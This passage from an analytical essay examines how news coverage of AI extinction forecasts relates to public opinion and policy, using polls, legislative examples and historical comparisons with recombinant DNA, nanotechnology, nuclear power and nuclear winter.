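Suppose the chance that AI kills all eight billion people is 1 percent. The expected number of deaths, meaning the probability multiplied by the number who would die, is

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

Eighty million people is more than the population of Britain, and the figure excludes everyone who would have been born later. That number seems to settle the argument in favour of putting extinction first.

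It doesn't, because a government can't buy the whole 80 million. What matters is how much a policy lowers the risk. If $N$ is the number of people, $p$ the chance of extinction and $r$ the fraction of that chance that a policy removes, the expected number of lives saved is

$$N \times p \times r$$

A rival policy that took the same money and parliamentary time would be certain to save 5,000 people from a present harm.

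| Chance of extinction | Share of it the policy removes | Expected lives saved | Compared with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | One tenth | 8,000,000 | Far more |
| 1 percent | One part in 100,000 | 800 | Fewer |
| 1 in a million | One tenth | 800 | Fewer |
| 1 percent | None | 0 | Fewer |

So someone can accept the 1 percent figure and still reasonably put present harms first if they think politicians don't know how to reduce the risk. If *Nature*'s editors are right that talk of doom speeds up the race, $r$ could be negative, in which case more attention would lead to more deaths. News coverage adds another uncertain step, since an article saves lives only if it leads to a policy that works.

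The calculation also counts only deaths, so it leaves out harms such as wrongful arrests and unfair mortgage refusals, which governments have good reason to care about. Some policies, such as the testing rules that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, might reduce both kinds of danger.

Ordinary people make much the same distinction between how likely a risk is and how much harm it would do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters about 18 dangers, from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Overall, voters rated the dangers as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and a larger share of voters wanted AI development to slow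 down.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across every class of risk, "effectively nullifying" the debate over near and distant dangers. This goes too far, because voters' ratings can't show how likely the dangers are or which policies would reduce them. A government may still have good democratic reasons to respond to what voters fear. The ratings from researchers may also not be typical, since the survey team emailed 8,000 researchers and only 120 agreed to take part.

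### Whether extinction talk distracts institutions

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines make individual readers care less about present harms. A parliament or a company might still give those harms less attention, because its time and money are limited. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument that institutions get distracted and tested it step by step. In their version, talk of existential risk affects companies and politicians in four ways that together draw attention away from the harms AI causes today.

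| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT explains that more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives have long had this influence, and in tobacco and energy they used it to play risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present embarrassments, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline |
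| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks |

Swoboda and colleagues add that even if all four effects were real, they wouldn't necessarily cause distraction, since attention to one danger from AI can spread to others. They call the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

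Their third and fourth replies are the best because they cite what companies and politicians did. The first two show only that another explanation is possible. Extinction talk could attract investors even if ChatGPT attracted more.

The reconstruction is also harder to defend than it needs to be, because a critic needs only one of the four effects, if it is large. And the California example can support the other side. The governor vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, but legislators had already spent months on it that they might have spent on something else.

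The main weakness is in the evidence that attention to present harms has grown. Swoboda and colleagues point to Google searches and to continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, but interest in everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT. If a legislature passed ten laws on present harms before the extinction debate and 15 after it, but would have passed 20 without it, the debate prevented five laws even though the number rose. Showing that there was no distraction would require an estimate of what would have happened without the debate, and nobody has one.

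One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That affiliation doesn't affect arguments that anyone can check. Overall, the arguments show that people who make the distraction claim have offered very little evidence for it, not that the claim is false.

### Polls before and after September 2026

Coverage could affect policy by changing what voters want, but the 2023 polls show little sign of this in the United States. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, the figure was 43 percent, and the share who were not at all concerned had risen from 17 to 23 percent. Between the two polls, the news had covered Geoffrey Hinton's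 departure from Google, the extinction statement and an international summit.

Concern may have risen and fallen again during those months, or the open letter in March may have raised it before the first poll. In Britain, by contrast, YouGov (2023) found that the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten points, a sudden increase after six years of tracking.

Later American polls differ widely on how many people fear extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from the following summer. Two more came out after Jacob Coxon's resignation, in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

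| Source | When | What people thought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Common Dreams | September 2026 | They fear AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

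Differences in question wording, rather than changes in fear of extinction, probably explain most of the variation in the table. The figure halves between the first two rows, which are eight months apart, although nothing in those months made AI look safer. It then almost triples over the summer, between the second and last rows. A person can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so questions about concern produce higher numbers than questions about likelihood. Jain also surveyed registered voters, while the Yahoo and Quinnipiac polls covered all adults.

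Polls that repeat a question are a better guide. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the split suggests that what people read, or which politicians they listen to, affects their concern. It doesn't show that September's headlines caused the rise among liberals, because YouGov (2025) had already found concern about extinction rising during 2025.

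Other opinions hardly moved. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The share who think AI is developing too fast was 63 percent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 percent in an early May poll that YouGov (2026) cites. It was 64 percent in a September survey, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, and without them its figure would have been 75 percent. These polls don't suggest that the public changed its mind in September, since most people had already thought for months that AI was developing too fast.

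YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern in mid-September. Fifty-three percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have displaced concern about jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and just as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. If extinction headlines had displaced job fears, support for protecting workers and for keeping AI under human control should not both have been high. However, respondents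 to such questions can call everything important.

Questions that force a choice reveal more about priorities. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. AI of any kind also ranks low beside other issues. Only 6 percent of voters in Jain's survey put it among their top two. About 2 percent of all voters both did so and thought extinction likely, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7 percent of those who expected extinction and roughly 5 percent of everyone else, a difference that rounding alone could explain. Expecting AI to end humanity apparently made almost no difference to whether people saw it as a leading political issue.

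September's headlines don't seem to have changed voters' priorities much. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) showed people more concerned about prices than before. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' main priorities just before the 3 November elections. A politician who read these polls would have seen strong support for rules on AI and little electoral danger in doing nothing.

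### What lawmakers worked on

Lawmakers continued to address present harms in 2023, which suggests that coverage of extinction risk did not take over the policy agenda. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on liability for AI-generated content, privacy technology, workers' rights, labelling, election interference, deepfakes and transparency. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, as well as safety tests for the most powerful models.

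Those bills are only examples, and members of Congress also proposed a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. A full count of bills by subject would have the same weaknesses as a count of articles. A bill that requires companies to test their models could be about chatbots that harm teenagers, loss of control or both. The count would also give a sweeping law the same weight as a bill that dies in committee. For example, California's 2025 law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes would be one entry among many deepfake bills.

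Lawmakers mostly write about near-term concerns. Press coverage may have taught them to see AI that way, but reporters and lawmakers could also have arrived at the same subjects without influencing each other. Lawmakers hear about deepfakes from constituents who have been victims, while superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone.

Research on other issues suggests that coverage has some influence on policy priorities. Stefaan Walgrave, Stuart Soroka and Michiel Nuytemans (2008) compared the subjects of Belgian news with those that parliament and government took up during the 1990s. The news affected parliament somewhat more than government, and newspapers had more effect than television. The effect was larger for crime and the environment than for foreign policy and the economy. AI doesn't clearly resemble any one of these issues, since a jobs story is about the economy and a warning about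 an international race is partly about foreign policy.

### The road to Bletchley, 2023

The clearest case of a government taking up extreme forecasts is Britain's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, bias and similar harms to society.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government was already acting on AI before the extinction statement made headlines on 30 May, so his announcement of the summit about a week later is weak evidence that the press led. In April, the government had promised £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI. On 24 May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, where they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to existential threats.

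So the same executives were warning the prime minister in private and the public through the news. Sunak might well have held the summit even if no newspaper had reported the statement. The release of GPT-4 in March could also have prompted the executives, the reporters and the government to act. Coverage probably helped Sunak attract other leaders and gave him a reason to hurry, but the dates don't show that it changed his mind.

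The summit did not necessarily distort policy priorities. Its organisers said they weren't trying to play down bias or disinformation, which they thought other international and national bodies could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, where governments discuss global warming rather than local air pollution. This division of labour is reasonable as long as other bodies do address bias and disinformation.

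### Autumn 2026

The United States government's first response in 2026 was the opposite of what the coverage might have encouraged. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

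Trump was clearly responding to a debate that had reached him through the press, but it is much less clear why his tone changed. In the meantime, leaders of the main AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown. Common Dreams quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who had urged the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, with the midterm elections weeks away. Officials had also had the summer to study the attack on Hugging Face. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the task force is at least as consistent with concern about security as with a reaction to headlines.

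The change was also limited. Reuters reported that Trump told reporters in early November that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States well ahead of China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Coverage may have put superintelligence on his agenda, but he had not accepted the remedy that most of those giving the warnings wanted.

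In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent AI safety standards even if they slowed development. Forty-seven percent thought companies should slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. If coverage influences policy through public opinion, that influence met strong resistance between public opinion and policy. Political spending may be one reason. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that AI billionaires had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. A study of news coverage alone would not account for this spending.

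Britain moved more slowly but in the direction of the warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* recorded rising worry in September, after the week of warnings. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill the same month. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

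This came almost three months after the first headlines, so many other things could have influenced it. Britain had responded to the warnings of 2023 by inviting other governments to a meeting, and Burnham may have been following established British policy as much as the news. He named loss of control as the problem instead of turning it into a promise about jobs. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles before a British law, so any binding rules were still some way off.

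### The votes on data centres

Americans got a more direct say on AI on 3 November, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

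Most of the opposition to data centres predated the extinction coverage, although the votes came eight weeks after Coxon's resignation. The Star reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water and noise. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour at about the same time. Annenberg's lower figure probably reflects its neutral option, which 30 percent chose. Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed.

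Events explain this sequence more easily than any of the others. Companies proposed data centres, residents worried about their bills, and local reporters and politicians both heard about it from the residents. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their main concern about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. Support for a data centre fell to 12 percent if it would add $50 to monthly energy bills.

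If the companies can't build elsewhere, these voters may have done more to slow AI than any warning of extinction had. A policy aimed at a near-term concern would then have affected an extreme risk as a side effect. It would be a clumsy way to address that risk, because a ban in one town doesn't make models trained in the next town safer.

### How researchers could separate the causes

To see which came first, researchers could start by recording, week by week, the extreme forecasts experts made, the articles about them, and the speeches, hearings and bills that mentioned them. If bills regularly followed articles, even after allowing for the number of earlier bills, coverage might be influencing legislation. If articles followed bills, reporters were probably covering what politicians did. But an event such as the attack on Hugging Face can cause articles within a day and a hearing within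 a month, and researchers using this method would wrongly conclude that the articles led to the hearing.

To isolate the effect of coverage on policy, researchers need something that changes the amount of coverage without changing the danger. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) used the Olympic Games. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters and the American government's decisions about relief. A disaster that happens during the Olympics gets less airtime, though its victims need just as much help. The government was less likely to send relief to these disasters, and the only plausible explanation is the reduced news coverage.

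The same design would work for AI warnings. Some resignations and open letters become public on quiet news days, and others on the day of an election or an earthquake. If politicians responded more often to the warnings from quiet days, that would show that coverage affects policy. A researcher who also compared each article with the original forecast could see whether politicians responded differently when the article replaced a warning about extinction with one about unemployment.

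This is hard to test because there have been few prominent warnings. Suppose researchers found 40, half of them on busy news days, and politicians responded to six of the 20 on quiet days and three of the 20 on busy days. Coverage would seem to have doubled the response, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Including state legislatures and other countries would help, because each warning could then produce many responses.

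Researchers can also change the coverage. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen policy subjects in randomly selected weeks. Over the week, the stories increased discussion of those subjects on Twitter by about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. A similar experiment could ask some groups of outlets to report a forecast of extinction directly, and others to report what the same forecaster expects for jobs. Researchers could then compare local legislators' questions and bills to see whether the angle affects policy, although small outlets may have little influence on a president or prime minister.

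Statistical methods alone can't show whether coverage prompted a single decision, such as Sunak's summit or Trump's task force. Somebody would have to read the officials' emails and drafts to find out whether the plan existed before the coverage.

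## How earlier technologies were covered

Journalists reported frightening forecasts about new technologies long before AI, and enough time has passed to see how both the forecasts and the coverage turned out. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and nuclear energy each prompted warnings of catastrophe as well as more ordinary worries about safety, cost and regulation.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer through the population.

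Hardy points out in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that the researchers themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

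Michael Altimore argued in 1982 that the press had treated the controversy over recombinant DNA mainly as a technical question of safety and neglected wider social and ethical questions. But scientists had done much of this narrowing before the press covered the debate. The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, so even an accurate report of the meeting would have been mostly about laboratory safety.

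Berg's group feared that a germ might escape from a laboratory, and sealed rooms are the obvious remedy for that danger, so stories about laboratory safety did not tone down the group's fear. They did leave out broader forecasts, such as the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's warning in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life".

The more frightening version did get into the news. In August 1976 the *New York Times Magazine* ran an article by the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri, "New Strains of Life—or Death", which raised the possibility of a cancer epidemic. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build, and the mayor talked about Frankenstein. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written during the debate, observed that molecular biology was getting local front-page coverage for the first time, and that scientists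 could no longer treat control of the research as theirs alone. *The recombinant DNA case* describes the same move from a voluntary moratorium to a political fight involving the public and Congress. Sweden had its own media debate from 1977 to 1981. Eklöf's *Debatten i debatten* calls it the country's first controversy over genetic engineering.

Business news was already on its way. Science for the People mentions biologists giving briefings on Wall Street and three patents held by General Electric. Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, analysed coverage in the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999 and found it overwhelmingly positive, with an emphasis on scientific progress and economic prospects, until the debate over cloning in the late 1990s. So good news, rather than a smaller danger, took the place of the warning. (Thirty years is a long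 period to average over, though, and a positive total is compatible with a year or two of alarm around 1976.)

Favourable coverage of a technology can also suit the people who want to develop it. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, start from the idea that power over policy depends partly on controlling how much attention an issue gets and framing it favourably. They use this to explain why genetically modified crops caused so little controversy in the United States for 25 years.

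In this case, evidence also supported the calmer coverage. In the late 1970s researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less dangerous than the virus. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began relaxing its rules in 1978. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin from genetically engineered bacteria. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of experiment that worried Berg.

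### Grey goo

Nanotechnology deals with materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves. If they escaped and could feed on almost anything, they might consume the living world and leave only "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton based his thriller *Prey* on a version of it.

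*A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) followed American and British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. Friedman and Egolf found more than 6,200 articles that mentioned nanotechnology, but only 367 with information about a health or environmental risk. Of these, 105 discussed runaway technology, meaning grey goo, self-copying "nanobots" and similar dangers. That is about 1.7 percent of the nanotechnology articles, compared with the 2.8 percent of AI articles in which Allaham and colleagues found an existential risk.

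| Subject | American articles (248) | British articles (119) |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway technology | 18.5% | 49.6% |
| Grey goo specifically | 9.3% | 41.2% |
| Health risks | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| Environmental risks | 70.2% | 60.5% |
| Regulation | 44.0% | 42.9% |

The figures for health and the environment are high partly because of how Friedman and Egolf chose articles. Their search required the word "environment" or "health", and they kept only articles about those risks. They would have excluded a column about nanobots that ignored both subjects, so the table can't show that journalists preferred writing about toxicity to writing about grey goo.

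Coverage of runaway technology ran from about 2000 to 2004. Articles based on scientific studies of health and environmental risks took over from about 2004, and articles on regulation became common in Britain that year and in the United States from 2005. At first sight, this is the shift that critics of AI coverage complain about, since stories about a machine that could consume the planet gave way to stories about the risks of sunscreen.

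But experts had shifted their focus before the press did. In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that nanotechnology didn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that deliberate misuse was a more serious worry than an accident. The next month two British scientific bodies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, reported that they had seen no evidence that anyone would build self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future. According to Friedman and Egolf, they recommended suspending the use of nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics until scientists had done more research. The biologist Eva Oberdörster had already announced in March 2004 that carbon molecules called buckyballs had harmed the brains of fish, and a 2008 study linked one type of carbon nanotube to asbestos-like reactions in rodents.

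An article about nanotubes and asbestos therefore matched what the scientists it quoted had said. Newspapers switched from the extreme forecast to the nearer danger because the forecast had lost support and the danger had gained some. The equivalent for AI would be Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger announcing that they no longer expected anyone to build superintelligence.

The British press also amplified the idea of grey goo somewhat. Prince Charles became the best-known person associated with it, and Friedman and Egolf attribute much of the difference between the two countries to him. They cite a study by Alison Anderson and colleagues in which 39 of 344 British articles mentioned his comments on the subject, often humorously. Friedman and Egolf list him among the people who raised the possibility of grey goo, but in July 2004 he wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used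 the expression and didn't believe that self-copying robots would devour the planet.

Coverage of nanotechnology also raised the familiar concern that investors would lose money. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* reports a survey of American news items in which 71 percent mentioned a benefit of nanotechnology and 24 percent mentioned a risk. The most common risk was to investments. Reporters now raise the same concern when they ask whether AI is a bubble.

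Nanotechnology's more familiar risks didn't hold the press's attention for long either. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* reported a dramatic rise in American risk stories, from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006. With three more years of data, Friedman and Egolf judged 2006 to be an outlier, and by 2009 the American count had fallen by half in a single year. David Weaver, Erica Lively and Bruce Bimber found a similar pattern in 137 articles from ten American newspapers and the Associated Press. Coverage of regulation surged briefly in 2005 and 2006, but journalists went back to writing about progress whenever there was no conflict to report.

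In August 2009, news broke that two workers had died and five had become seriously ill after working with nanoparticles in a Chinese paint factory. The *Telegraph* in Britain covered the story, but none of the American newspapers in Friedman and Egolf's study mentioned it. Friedman and Egolf suspect that American editors saw the story as an industrial accident in China involving a technology few readers had heard of. Grey goo had been out of the news for years by then, yet this real danger still got very little space. The press does not always pay more attention to real dangers once it drops speculative ones, though people who want it to drop them often assume it will.

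Friedman and Egolf also complain that most articles covered separate events, such as the release of a report, which made it hard for readers to follow how the risks were changing. A reviewer for Knight Science Journalism replied, "That's news for you." Both are right, and the same habit of covering separate events explains why news coverage of extinction from AI keeps stopping between resignations and open letters.

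Of the 367 articles, some 116 reported calls for new or tighter rules, but only about 11 percent mentioned the proposal, from the Royal Society among others, to halt some manufacturing or sales until scientists knew more. Reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation also often left out the temporary ban he had suggested. Some narrower rules followed. Since 2013, for instance, the European Union has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterial ingredients.

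### Nuclear power

Coverage of nuclear power went the other way, from reassuring to alarming. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) followed it from 1945 to the 1980s in television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each made up of a central frame and the images, slogans and arguments that usually go with it. Until the 1970s the "progress" package had almost no competition. In October 1966 some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the press paid little attention. Gamson and Modigliani argue that this was because a dangerous civilian reactor didn't fit the only story journalists had about nuclear power.

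*Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes the "peaceful atom" as a kind of sedative that numbed people's fear of nuclear weapons by promising endless energy. Reactors made atomic energy seem familiar, much as wooden cabinets had done for radio, while the warheads remained just as destructive. This is less like a jobs headline on an extinction warning, because newspapers that reported on reactors covered the bomb separately and weren't misreporting anyone's warning about it.

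The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 made two other frames dominant, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, by the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet. One was runaway technology, in which people can no longer control what they have built. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". The other was public accountability, in which the problem is careless companies and weak regulators. After 2001, politicians and the industry began to promote nuclear power as a route to energy independence, and later as a way to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Ainsworth (2026), a doctoral dissertation, traces the same shift from unacceptable hazard to climate solution.

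The newer frames came from blackouts, oil prices and global warming. Reactors did become safer in some ways over those decades, but that doesn't explain the new frames. So journalists can change how they present a danger even when the danger stays much the same.

Three Mile Island is also the favourite example of people who accuse the press of scaremongering. The Los Angeles Times (1994) pointed out that the accident killed nobody, and that residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than by staying. It quoted the journalist Henry Fairlie, who blamed frightening coverage for nearly paralysing nuclear power in America.

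The coverage can't be the only cause of nuclear power's decline, because American utilities had been ordering fewer reactors since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand grew more slowly. But if it contributed, it may have led to many deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Every reactor that went unbuilt because of fear would have prevented more. Coverage that amplifies a danger can therefore also lead to deaths, but nobody reports on the lung disease that a cancelled reactor would have prevented.

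### Nuclear winter

In 1983 an extreme forecast got into the news and stayed there without being turned into a more familiar concern. On 30 October the Sunday supplement *Parade*, which went to more than 10 million Americans, published Carl Sagan's article "Nuclear Winter" (Sagan, 1983). Sagan, an astronomer who presented the popular television series *Cosmos*, had calculated with four colleagues that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block out the sun, so that crops would fail and survivors would freeze or starve. Their scientific paper, published two months later, said that nobody could rule out human extinction.

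Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that a war using less than half of the American and Soviet arsenals could cut sunlight by 90 percent or more and lower average temperatures to about −25°C. It quoted Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, who called the projections "premature", and added that Teller's associates thought the true effects might be only a half or a third as bad. It then gave Sagan's remedy, which was to cut the number of warheads from 17,000 to fewer than 1,000. The article reported the claim directly, included criticism, and kept the part of the message that many reports on Coxon dropped.

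Sagan wrote the *Parade* article himself, so his forecast reached readers without passing through a reporter. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the organisers of a conference on the findings had hired a public-relations agency that April for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, adds that the agency recruited artists to illustrate the theory and helped set up a satellite link with Soviet scientists, and that a hundred media representatives attended. A forecaster who answers a reporter's questions at the end of an interview about products has none of these advantages.

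The subject also helped. Tens of thousands of nuclear weapons already existed, and people had feared them for decades. The more familiar danger was the immediate effects of a nuclear war, which Sagan estimated would kill more than a billion people, so an editor would have found it hard to make the forecast less alarming by comparing the two.

Opponents often dismissed the nuclear winter theory by attacking Sagan. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes the personal attacks, including the columnist William F. Buckley's joke that Sagan was arrogant enough to pass for Buckley. Sagan was an easy target because he opposed the arms race and had announced the findings in a popular magazine before the scientific paper appeared. One of his main allies, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, had also predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve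 in the 1970s. Brian Martin's essay *Nuclear winter* argues that political interests influenced both the models and the criticism of them. That is probably true, but it doesn't help estimate how cold a nuclear winter would be.

Sagan emphasised the worst predictions in public, as Smithsonian magazine acknowledges. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published calculations suggesting that a nuclear war would cause something more like a "nuclear fall", which could ruin harvests but probably wouldn't kill everyone. Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) traces the rise and fall of the science. Newspapers covered revisions in both directions. The Press' *Nuclear winter theory gets new lease of life* (1989) reported in New Zealand that sooty smoke might cool the world by 5°C more than scientists had assumed. Browne's *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990) reported in the *New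 York Times* that Sagan's team had lowered its estimates.

All this coverage doesn't seem to have made people expect a war. Powell found that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining by autumn 1983, when about 100 million of them watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Powell suggests that more immediate concerns such as unemployment shaped how people reacted.

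This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Nuclear winter is a claim about how bad a war would be, not how likely one is. Sagan argued that leaders who understood it would be less likely to strike first, so a reader who believed his article could reasonably have become less worried about a war starting. Powell's point about what readers could do is stronger. *Parade* suggested writing to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, which gave readers little they could do to prevent the end of civilisation.

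Smithsonian magazine reports that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan to Reagan in 1988 as an influence on ending proliferation, and that by 2017 the world had about a quarter as many nuclear weapons as in the 1980s. The end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for most of that reduction. The forecast remains untested. Sagan said at the time that nobody could check the consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "or at least, not more than once" (quoted in The World, 2016).

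### Big data and generative AI

A more recent study, *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026), compared British coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), which has an extreme forecast attached, with coverage of big data, a related technology that doesn't. The sample contained 240 articles about generative AI, published between March and December 2023, and 248 about big data, from 2011 to 2023. Graves-Sandriman read 20 articles from each group closely, listed words for the themes she found, then searched all 488 articles for those words and checked each match in context.

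Journalists presented both big data and generative AI as advanced, revolutionary and important, especially generative AI. Words suggesting a revolution appeared in 63.8 percent of articles about generative AI and 32.1 percent of those about big data. Coverage of both technologies was vague about benefits and specific about concerns. The main worry about big data was privacy, while the two main worries about generative AI were misinformation and a threat to humanity's existence.

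The existential threat came near the top of the list, which suggests that newspapers do not automatically turn every alarming technology into a story about familiar harms. It ranked that high even though the search required "generative AI" or a similar phrase in the headline or opening. The extinction statement spoke only of "AI", so the search would have missed many reports on it.

However, the articles about big data cover twelve years, while those about generative AI all come from the ten months that included the statement and the Bletchley summit, when an extinction warning was about as newsworthy as it had ever been. Graves-Sandriman also did all the coding herself, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have found the same frames. And no prominent expert predicted that big data would wipe out humanity, so concerns about privacy can't have displaced such a forecast.

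### What unfulfilled warnings can't show

Coverage of gene splicing shifted towards medicine and profits, and coverage of nanotechnology towards sunscreen. No one died from "grey goo", the self-replicating nanomachines that some people had feared. These cases may suggest that domestication does little harm, but they don't prove it.

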